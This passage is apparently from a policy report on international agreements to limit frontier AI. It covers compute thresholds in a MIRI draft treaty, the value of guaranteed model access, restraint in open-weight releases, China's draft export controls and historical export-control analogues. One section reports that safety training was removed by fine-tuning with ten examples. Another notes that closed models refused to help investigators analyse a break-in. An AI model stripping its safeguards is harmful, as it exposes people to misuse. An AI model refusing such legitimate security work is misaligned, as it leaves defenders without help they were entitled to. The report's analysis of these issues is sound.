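| | No frontier programme, such as Uganda | Mid-sized programme, such as Switzerland | Frontier state, such as the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Gives up a project it probably had not planned | Can't repeat Apertus, which used almost seven times the limit | Can't repeat GPT-5, which used about 66 times the limit |
| Further training | Can still make Sunflower without approval | Can't repeat its latest update to Apertus | Must stop large improvements to existing models |
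| Chips | Registers its larger servers | Registers its supercomputer | Registers nearly all its AI data centres |
| Research | Has few affected projects | Stops university work on more efficient training | Stops most work on better general-purpose models |
| Control over the rules | None | None | A veto |

Uganda could carry on almost as before. Sunflower's developers could repeat their main training run more than 40 times before reaching the level that needs approval. The MIRI draft counts further training separately from the base model's original training, so the computation used to train Qwen would not count against Uganda.

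Switzerland would lose much more. Training the latest 70-billion-parameter Apertus on 2 trillion extra tokens took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. That is about eight times the limit on further training, so Switzerland could keep the current Apertus but could not make another update of that size. The middle-income country with the national data centre would be in a similar position if it went ahead with its plan for a language model.

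A country that makes chips would give up more. South Korea's memory factories would be monitored, and its engineers could not work on more efficient AI chips. The United States and China could also cap how many AI chips the world produced each year.

Frontier states would have to stop their largest projects, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. In return, the United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council. Each would have a veto, and together they could amend the text without the other signatories' consent. The head of the technical body could also tighten the training limits immediately for 30 days if a delay would create a security risk. A smaller state would therefore accept limits that others could later tighten.

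### Losing control over chips

Even a state that never trains a model would have to register some of its servers. The MIRI threshold is sixteen H100s, which together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, while Kimi K3's weights alone take up at least 1.4 terabytes. Any cluster able to hold K3 in its chips' memory would therefore be over the threshold. The clinic's single graphics card would be well below it.

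Before signing, the ministry in the earlier example could run K3 on its own servers without asking anyone. After signing, inspectors would need continuous access to check that the ministry wasn't training a forbidden model. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the ministry would have to switch them off. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

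The ministry runs its own copy partly to guard against a foreign cutoff like the one in June 2026. Under the MIRI draft, it would still have the weights but would need foreign inspectors' approval to keep using the servers. A government should ask for a promise that it can keep running existing models even during a dispute with a supplier.

A state that left the agreement would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters, so it would not regain the position it held before signing. A state that never joined would also lose computing power, because members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips and its existing machines would gradually wear out. It could still rent chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too, along with access to hosted models.

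These restrictions make it worse for a state to stay out of the agreement. A state might sign mainly to keep buying chips, even if the guarantee of better models added little. The agreement would then depend less on generosity and more on the threat of exclusion. The draft also permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against forbidden projects, including those of non-members, so a state that refused to sign would still not be free to build them.

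### Models that are already public

An agreement can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and people can run small models on unregistered hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not feasibly prevent people from using published weights. They instead set a lower threshold for further training, to limit large modifications.

That threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is about 430 times the compute used in Sunflower's main run and 40 times that used in the continued pre-training of the larger SEA-LION. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster just small enough to avoid registration could reach it in about ten weeks. Inspectors would have trouble finding such a cluster, and the agreement would need a rule for adding up several smaller runs on the same model.

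Fine-tuning within the limit could still bring large gains. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model, although it isn't known how much computing power that took. A country could also collect more examples of its own work, such as corrected tax letters or medical notes, and train the model on those.

Better tools can improve a model without changing its weights. A program might let an old model search a database, run its own code and correct the errors it finds. The model can also try a problem several times and compare its answers. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors watch for such gains, because a new way of prompting could make an old model much more capable.

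Using more inference compute can also improve a free model's results. In early 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much per token as GPT-5.2, so a user could have it process about four times as much text for the same money. If the extra attempts produced equally good answers, guaranteed access to the better model would add nothing. But extra compute wouldn't help with a task that the free model can't do at all, and the supplier could use the same methods to improve its closed model. A state therefore shouldn't assume that an old free model will catch up by itself or that its abilities will stay fixed.

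### When the frontier stops but open models continue

An agreement that halts frontier training could destroy the value of its own guarantee of access. Suppose it limits the training of new models to 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used far more than that, and that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used less. Open developers could carry on much as before while the largest closed projects stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that better data and methods would continue to improve models below such a limit.

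If closed companies stop improving their best models when free models are four months behind, the lag shrinks to three months after one month and to zero after four. In the earlier example with yearly doubling, the guarantee's share of AI's value falls from 21% to nothing over those four months.

Open developers might catch up more slowly than that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The middle column shows what happens if open developers move at half their previous speed.

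| Months after the halt | Open developers keep their speed | Open developers slow by half | Open releases stop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 21% |

If the best model is worth $1 billion a year to the country, the guarantee is worth about $36 million in total in the first case and about $71 million in the second. The state's obligations would continue long after that benefit ended. Any remaining value would come from free computing power, reliable hosting or other help that a downloaded model doesn't include.

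Closed developers' progress would not necessarily stop permanently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a closed developer would need about 21 months to match GPT-5 within the 10²⁵ limit, and could then move ahead again. That would give open developers plenty of time to catch up, but they might later fall behind again.

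A stricter limit would slow open developers as well. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the MIRI limit on new models. With the same threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency, its developer would need about 20 months before it could train an equally capable model from scratch within that limit, and longer to match today's best closed models. The guarantee would keep some value in the meantime. If the ban on research into more efficient training also worked, the gap could last much longer.

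If open releases stopped on the same day as frontier training, free models would stay four months behind the frontier. The guarantee would then be worth $206 million a year, or about $1 billion over five years, compared with $36 million in total if open developers kept going. Better tools and fine-tuning could still narrow the gap. Narrowing it by one month would cut the share from 21% to 16%.

A supplier therefore has a strong reason to want open releases frozen too, but China has a strong reason to refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Freezing both open and closed models would leave it there if American closed models were ahead when the freeze began. Letting open developers catch up would meet China's objection, but the supplier would then have little to offer everyone else.

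### How much a state should ask for

Many states would give up little by signing. If a country like Uganda hired two people at $60,000 each to maintain its chip register and deal with inspectors, it would cost $120,000 a year, far less than the $27 million that better models added to routine uses in the worked example. If the country never intended to train a large model, a modest guarantee could make the agreement worthwhile, and the supplier would not need to offer more.

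This reasoning leaves out what the country might be able to build later. The ministry's sixteen chips would now need about 20 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. If the computation needed for the same result fell threefold each year, then five years from now the same chips could achieve that result in about a month. A state with no real chance of building such a model today could become able to build one before a long agreement ended.

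Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might hold for only a couple of years before another developer caught up. The two countries would want to prevent that, so other countries' signatures have some value to them. A small state has the most bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards it would have given up the project it could have threatened to start, and under the MIRI draft it would lose its larger clusters if it left the agreement.

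This leverage is limited. A coalition that included both the United States and China could cut off a holdout's chips or impose sanctions, and most small states could not credibly threaten to build a frontier model. A state that hosts large data centres, trains skilled engineers or makes chip components has a better case for asking for more.

A rough calculation can show which position a country is in. In the worked example, the guarantee added $131 million a year. Suppose a successful domestic AI industry would be worth $1 billion a year more, after costs, than buying from abroad. The state should sign if it thinks the chance of success is below about 13%, and ask for more if it is higher. If frontier development had stopped and free models had caught up, the guarantee would add nothing, while even a 1% chance of building a successful industry would be worth $10 million a year.

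The longer the agreement lasts, the less the government should rely on that estimate. After a five-year term, it could reassess its chances of building a large model and would still have its chips. The MIRI draft would not give it that opportunity, so it should ask for more in return even if it thinks it will probably never build one.

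## Securing restraint in open releases

A benefit guarantee would be worth more if free models fell further behind, so a supplier might try to persuade open developers to stop or at least delay their releases. Nearly all the leading developers would have to agree, because one near-frontier open model is enough for every government that has the hardware to run it.

### Why one remaining publisher is enough

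In Raschka's December figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing today, the country in the worked example would lose nothing at first, because it could keep using Kimi. After 84 days, Kimi would be 177 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's newest model would be just as good. If Amazon kept publishing at the same lag, the country would fall no further behind.

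The table shows the position a year later, with the total value of AI to the country held at $1 billion.

| Who still publishes | Lag a year later | What the guarantee adds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 93 days | $89 million |
| American developers, led by Amazon | 177 days | $122 million |
| One developer a year behind the frontier | 365 days | $190 million |
| Nobody | 458 days | $221 million |

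If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models, guaranteed access would add $132 million more in value than it does now. Amazon could cancel three-quarters of that increase if it alone kept releasing them. A developer a year behind would cancel less than a quarter, so an agreement could leave out projects such as Switzerland's Apertus, which trails the best free models on most tests.

The promises also have to last. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of keeping their promise for a year, the chance that all ten would keep it would be only about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. Those odds could improve if one government enforced the rule on several companies, but they could worsen if one company's breach released the others from their promises.

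### What a follower gains by publishing

A company a few months behind the leaders has more reason to publish its model than they do, because a free model attracts customers. That reason gets stronger as competitors stop publishing. Suppose five such companies equally split $500 million a year from hosting and supporting their open models. If four of them stopped, the fifth could earn the whole $500 million instead of $100 million. If a supplier offered to pay them to stop, each company would therefore hold out to be the last to agree. If all five demanded what a sole publisher could earn, the supplier would have to pay $2.5 billion a year, five times what they earn together.

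Commey describes a private developer as weighing its profit against the share of the harm it expects to bear. A company that would make $100 million by publishing a model that would cause $1 billion of harm will publish if it expects to bear less than 10% of that harm. If a competitor is about to publish an equally good model, the company's own release adds much less harm, so even a conscientious company may go ahead, and its competitor can reason the same way.

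Some developers have held back without an agreement. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with the smallest version. Baidu, which had turned towards open models in 2025, kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. When one company delays or withholds a model, it does little to lengthen the lag if others at the same level keep publishing theirs.

A government doesn't have to pay its own companies to stop releasing open-weight models, because it can order them to, but it has no such power over foreign companies. Any lasting restraint would therefore need both the United States and China to take part.

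### China's draft export controls

In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the talks covered open and closed models, including some not yet released. The draft rules that followed in October were much less strict about open releases.

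The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published the draft jointly with the science ministry on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue is divided into prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, and restricted ones, which go through a review.

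A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, applies these tests to current models.

| Model | Test it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Published version exempt |
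| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Published version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | Exempt, because the weights are public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Restricted, because the model is closed |

The exemption covers technology already made public through open release or academic papers. A new open release would need a licence if it met one of the tests, but the licence would be automatic. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the ministry's spokesperson, describes a system in which companies can generally export as soon as they have filed. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes past releases, which fall outside the rules, from future ones.

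Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through an API or an app. Installing one on servers abroad would count as an export, though Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that a Chinese company could get easier treatment if it used its own overseas cloud. So a foreign ministry could still download the next Kimi, but would need Chinese approval to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers.

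Closed weights therefore give China something to offer its WAICO partners that its published models do not. According to CCTV News, the ministry promised extra help with technology exports between WAICO members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring companies from 16 October to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient and its country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

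Registration does not seem to have delayed open releases. Six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). That suggests Beijing wanted these releases to continue, although two well-known companies may have been handled faster than a small one would be.

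Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue since. The draft gives little support to the fear, which CNAS raised about Chinese export controls, that Beijing is turning away from open weights. But it would make open releases easier to restrict later, because developers would already be filing for permission and the government could slow or refuse a release without building a new system. A state that relies on Chinese models should assume that it might get little warning of such a change.

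The three tests would also need work before an international agreement could use them. The first uses the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, which even GPT-5 probably didn't reach. A developer can stay below 2 trillion parameters by building a smaller model, which may be just as good. Only the top-ten test adjusts as the best models improve, and its result depends on which ranking is used. Kimi K3 led a ranking for website coding in the same month that government testers found it far behind on cyber attacks.

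The draft has separate entries for some cyber technologies, which would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. General-purpose models can do some of this work, so the effect on open releases will depend on how officials apply those entries. A rule aimed at these abilities could interest both governments, since each fears attacks on its own networks.

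### American measures and the Trump–Xi talks

The United States has acted against the use of Chinese models and the companies that make them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Chinese commerce ministry protested an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products and services. The ministry also objected to recent sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets.

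Neither measure stops a ministry in Kampala or Jakarta from downloading Qwen. The order reduces demand in one market and might make Chinese developers more eager for users elsewhere. The sanctions could increase the lag if they kept followers from copying American methods.

An agreement between the two governments would do more to secure restraint. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and Xi later visited the United States. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that after that visit the two countries agreed to begin discussions on AI and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. In its October protest, the Chinese ministry urged the United States to make good use of the AI dialogue. Neither account mentions limits on model releases.

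The two governments can at least raise the subject in the dialogue. So far, each has acted alone, and the other has responded with a complaint or a threat. Wendy Cutler, a trade expert quoted by China Money Network, warned that the United States might soon retaliate for the October draft. Either side could therefore easily see a proposal for joint restraint as an attempt to weaken its companies.

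### Who has to wait when developers hold back

Restraint is supposed to keep dangerous abilities from attackers while defenders prepare. Commey asks whether attackers or defenders would wait longer. A spy agency or a rich criminal group can get round a restriction by stealing or distilling the model, but a hospital's security team usually can't.

The model gives each group a rate at which it finds an adequate substitute, λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. Withholding a model gives the adversaries an advantage in access if, and only if,

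λ_S > λ_D.

Commey's starting rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the chance of having a substitute is therefore 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Publishing the model on the first day would have raised both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

This is not enough to justify publishing. Commey also includes opportunists, who would misuse a free model but wouldn't bother to find a substitute for a restricted one. Publishing gives them almost the full 100 points. Suppose a model does as much good in a defender's hands as harm in a sophisticated adversary's. Defenders' 11-point advantage then offsets the opportunists' gain only if a model does less than about 11% as much harm in an opportunist's hands as in a sophisticated adversary's. This calculation leaves out the everyday benefits of a free model, which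 favour publishing, and the fact that it can't be recalled, which favours waiting.

The starting rates are assumptions, and no one has yet measured the real ones. The model also assumes that one group's success doesn't affect the other's, although a single leak could supply both. Commey tested thousands of combinations of 13 inputs, and each of four release policies came out best for some of them. How often each did so depended heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

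It does have an implication for a general halt, which Commey's single developer could not bring about. A group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route it can use, and one route is another developer's open release. Suppose, using an invented split, that this route accounts for 0.45 of the adversaries' 0.95 and 0.60 of the defenders' 0.70. If all open developers stopped, the adversaries' rate would fall to 0.50 and the defenders' to 0.10.

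| Chance of a substitute after one year | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One developer holds back | 61% | 50% |
| All open developers hold back | 39% | 10% |

The general halt delays adversaries much more than one company's restraint does, but it sets defenders back even more. A benefit guarantee could reduce this harm by giving defenders in the signatory states immediate access, though defenders in other states would still have to wait.

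### The fairness objection

The first argument for restraint is that people can easily remove a published model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They did this to an open model and, through its fine-tuning service, to a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes rightly concludes that limits on open weights address only one part of the problem, though a host can at least monitor its fine-tuning service and close it.

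Gomes's stronger objection concerns who pays for restraint. A halt would leave countries without large data centres more dependent on foreign hosts.

In the worked example, free models now give the country $911 million of the $1 billion a year that the best models would be worth. A year after all open releases stopped, they would give it $779 million. The guarantee would then be worth $132 million a year more to the country, because its alternative would be worse by that amount. By bringing about the halt, the supplier would gain the leverage to charge up to $132 million a year more for the same service.

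A poorer state could still be better off if restraint prevented enough attacks on its banks and hospitals. Commey shows that the figures needed to judge this are missing, and a government has good reason to distrust a supplier that provides them itself.

The supplier could separate safety from leverage by compensating all states, whether or not they signed, with cheap hosted access to a model about three months behind the frontier. Safeguards would stay in place, and most of the $132 million would return to the countries that had lost it. The supplier would again be bargaining over roughly $89 million, which it could accept if it worried mainly about misuse. The compensation would still be incomplete, because a host can see what its users send and can cut them off, as the suspension of June 2026 showed.

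Gomes also argues that restriction drives AI use out of sight, as people turn to unapproved tools, smuggled hardware and providers not subject to Western rules. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

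Both examples show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but neither involves unpublished weights. An employee can open a forbidden website in seconds, but someone would have to steal an unreleased model before using it. The argument is more convincing for models already released. If new releases stopped, people would keep adapting the old ones, perhaps with less help from the developers and testers who now look for faults in public.

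Gomes objects to some restrictions more than others. He thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which is close to what a benefit guarantee offers, would keep more users where someone can check for misuse. He prefers to leave weights open and put the controls in the chips, which could record training runs and limit unapproved work. Chips already in use lack those controls, and a ministry that bought its own servers to escape foreign control might become subject to it again when it replaces them.

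### Delay, risk thresholds and early access

Developers could agree to delay publishing their models rather than stop publishing them. If all of them waited an extra six months, Kimi's lag would grow from 93 days to about nine months, and the guarantee would add $159 million a year in the worked example instead of $89 million. Countries outside the agreement would still get each model eventually. A developer would give up less than under a permanent ban, but it could attract a lot of attention by publishing a month before its competitors.

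Delaying every model would hold up translation and tutoring as well as cyber attacks. A risk threshold would hold back only models that reached an agreed score when independent testers tried them on a list of dangerous tasks. Kimi K3 would have passed a test based on the most serious kind of attack, which it never achieved in the British and American trials.

The threshold should be a fixed level of ability. If testers only compared a new model with those already public, each release could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. Size is a poor substitute for testing because, as Gomes points out, small models that run on ordinary computers may fall below the compute thresholds in European law.

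Such a rule would protect less of the guarantee's value. In the worked example, frontier-only work accounts for $50 million a year, and some of that is cyber defence. Routine uses would stay free, so the fairness objection would be much weaker.

Developers could also release models with safeguards on by default. A skilled attacker would remove them, but some opportunists wouldn't bother. Commey recommends measuring how much misuse the safeguards deter separately from how much legitimate work they obstruct. The obstruction can be serious, as Hugging Face's investigators found when closed models refused to help them analyse a break-in.

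Under a defender-first release, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it on a fixed date. The early period helps a defender only if it has its new protection in place before publication and before the adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year and the early period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

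The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for the adversaries. The defenders' speeds are invented.

| Length of early access | Defenders need three months on average | Defenders need a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 32% |
| 12 months | 80% | 44% |

Fast defenders gain little from a second six months. Slow defenders do badly even with a full year, and would gain more from engineers who could help them finish sooner. The formula also assumes that no recipient leaks the model, but a leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows.

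Who gets early access matters as much as when they get it. In June 2026, the first organisations allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again were American. If early access works that way, a hospital in Kenya gets the model on the same day as people who might attack the hospital. A supplier could promise early access to each signatory's cyber agency, along with help protecting hospitals and power companies. The head start would end when the model was published, so the promise would have to cover every new model.

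## Checking the estimate against earlier technologies

The calculations suggest that free models remove most of a supplier's leverage over routine work but much less over work that needs a frontier model. Earlier technologies offer a rough check. Since the 1990s, the United States has tried to withhold strong encryption, fast computers, detailed satellite images and armed drones from some or all foreign buyers. Advanced jet engines are a useful contrast because very few companies can build them.

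For each case, we ask what the supplier could withhold, what substitute appeared, how fast the supplier's leverage fell, and how much of it remained.

American export officials have long had to address a version of the second question. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required them to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether buyers could get a controlled product from foreign sources in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. If buyers could, requiring a licence would do little except cost American exporters sales. The president could still keep the control for reasons of national security.

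The same test helps with AI. Anyone can copy a published model, so its supply is unlimited and only its quality is in doubt. A rival's chips, by contrast, could be good enough and still fail because the rival makes too few.

### Encryption that anyone could copy

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so there are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In the early 1990s the US government generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits, which a well-equipped attacker could break.

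In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email with much longer keys. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case, though a conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad.

The government loosened its rules in stages. In December 1998, it created a licence exception that covered some products for banks (Federal Register, 1998). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) went much further in January 2000, allowing companies to sell encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers in all but a few sanctioned countries, after a technical review. Developers of open-source encryption didn't need a review. They only had to tell the government where the code was on the internet, or send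 a copy, by the time they published it.

Sales to foreign governments still needed an American licence unless the product counted as "retail". To decide whether it did, officials considered how widely it sold and whether the customer would need substantial support from the supplier. A company also needed a licence to run a private network for a foreign government agency. American control therefore lasted longest where the customer depended on the supplier's continuing work, as a customer of a hosted model does.

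Even this control soon weakened for friendly countries. Later in 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's second *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and other buyers in the European Union and eight more countries. Foreign competition probably influenced that decision. In January the bureau had promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members.

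Eight and a half years passed between PGP's release and the January 2000 rule. A determined user had strong encryption for nearly all of that time. The controls mainly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their American software.

### Computers and a rising threshold

Fast computers can help a military design weapons, so the US government required licences to export them to countries such as China, India and Russia. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). After a revision in January 1996, exporters had to work out whether each buyer was civilian or military and keep records of every machine above 2,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls*, testimony by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

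The threshold above which computer exports needed a licence reached 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. The threshold had therefore risen nearly sevenfold in 17 months. By 2006 officials had replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed.

It is less clear that foreign competition forced these changes. GAO found significant limitations in the Stanford University study of foreign availability that had been central to the 1996 revision. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in the countries of most concern, according to GAO's separate testimony on *Export Controls*, which summarised a September 1998 report. GAO also concluded that those countries couldn't buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without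 restrictions.

By 2002 officials had a different argument. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, they expected computers with 32 ordinary Intel processors to reach the market in large numbers that year, and they gave evidence that a country could link many small computers to rival a supercomputer. GAO still found that the increases "were not adequately justified".

The argument about linked computers was the better one, because it held even if no foreign company made supercomputers. The US government could hardly control every office machine that might become part of a cluster. But GAO's evidence from 1998 suggests that the government began to give up leverage before it had to, and exporters had not yet lost the sales they feared losing.

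Enforcement was imperfect as well. GAO (1998) mentions 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

This case has two lessons for designers of access bargains. Any fixed performance limit becomes outdated quickly, which is also why the AI Diffusion Rule's compute threshold was adjustable. A supplier's own exporters will also press it to allow sales, so its leverage can shrink even without a serious rival.

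### Satellite images of Israel

In 1994 an American satellite company announced plans for a ground station in Saudi Arabia, which would have given the Saudis detailed images of Israel. After Israeli lobbying, the company promised that its satellites would not cover Israel. In September 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which allows American companies to release images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources.

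In *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, Zerbini and Fradley trace how officials applied the law. The officials first set the limit at 1 metre, which roughly means each pixel covers a square metre of ground. In July 1998 they decided that images this sharp were not yet reliably on sale, and moved the limit to 2 metres.

It stayed there for 22 years. From 2012 the French Pléiades satellites offered images at 0.5 metres, and eventually covered all of Israel and Palestine. South Korea's Kompsat-3A, launched in 2015, offered a sharper substitute at 0.4 metres, but its archive still covered only 6% of Israel when Zerbini and Fradley were writing.

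The limit outlasted the conditions that justified it partly because nobody tested the market carefully. The archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley found that regulators had promised yearly reviews but never published the findings in the official register. Companies and researchers had come to treat the 2-metre limit as fixed.

*Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), an official review, counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries with satellites that could take sharper images than the limit allowed. Of the 16 operators and resellers contacted for the review, five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. American resellers could legally sell the foreign images, so the law restricted American satellites but did not keep the images out of the American market.

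The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) then changed the limit to 0.4 metres. One pixel at the old limit covers as much ground as 25 at the new one. The department found that a few foreign sources already produced sharper images or soon would, but judged that buyers couldn't get those images readily and consistently.

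### What control of images still achieved in 2026

The US government kept more power over new images than the Israeli case suggests. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the American company Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In April, at the government's request, it began to withhold indefinitely images of Iran and the conflict region taken since 9 March, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). Customers could still get some images case by case.

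Journalists and researchers lost a source they relied on but still had others. SatNews (2026) reports that the *Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and major pieces of equipment at American military sites, using images from Iranian state-affiliated media that independent analysts had checked.

Iran had Chinese suppliers of images. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) announced sanctions on three Chinese companies in May. The department accused one of publishing images of American military activity and the other two of supplying or collecting images for Iran. One of the three, Chang Guang, had evidently continued its work despite being under American sanctions since December 2023.

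The restriction therefore worked well against ordinary customers of American companies but poorly against the adversary it targeted. Similarly, Anthropic's customers lost the service at once during the June 2026 suspension, while anyone with a good substitute could keep working.

### Armed drones and new sellers

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, are supposed to restrict exports of missiles and large drones. They should normally refuse to sell the most capable category. The United States applied this rule strictly to armed drones, and before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had any.

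China sold drones to countries that the United States had turned down. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* gives Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data* shows that China exported 181 drones to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, with 41% going to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In the same period, China delivered 163 strike-capable drones.

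Of 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019, 11 bought them from China, according to Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. The United States exported them only to France.

Turkey overtook China in armed drone sales. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records about 45 sales by Turkey, 18 by China and six by the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Buyers had seen Turkish drones succeed in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and Turkey delivered quickly. In November 2026, Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) counted 24 countries that had first obtained armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

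The US government loosened its policy in July 2020, when it began to treat some drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. It still rarely exported armed drones afterwards, according to CNAS. In September 2025 it loosened the policy further by beginning to review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that the government eased controls again in August 2026, partly because buyers could now get some of the restricted items around the world.

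Scholars disagree about whether American restraint was bound to fail. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* argued that the spread of armed drones was not inevitable, but recognised that other sellers could take the market, as they did when the United States restricted satellite exports in the 1990s. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, later called the spread "inevitable because of Chinese exports" in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. The sales figures support Horowitz on the outcome, but they don't show what would have happened if the United States had sold more drones with conditions attached in 2011, before its rivals were established.

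American drones have still kept some buyers. Drone Wars reports that Jordan was unhappy with its six Chinese drones and put them up for sale, and that by 2019 only one of Iraq's was working. Saudi Arabia had been one of China's best customers, yet it asked for more than 100 American MQ-9s in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for one American model at $12 billion. A supplier with a better product can therefore still attach conditions to a sale, though a buyer with a cheaper offer from Turkey will accept fewer of them.

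### Jet engines, where suppliers stayed few

The blades in a jet engine's turbine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. To keep them intact, manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, run cooling air through internal channels and add a ceramic coating. Textbooks and patents explain the principles, but a factory can't learn from them how to make thousands of blades with hardly any faults. A new engine also needs years of testing before an airline will trust it.

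India began developing its Kaveri fighter engine in the 1980s, but its Tejas fighter uses General Electric engines. China started work on its WS-10 engine in the same decade and was still buying Russian fighter engines in the 2010s. It has since put its own engines in newer fighters, so its suppliers lost leverage, but only after about 30 years.

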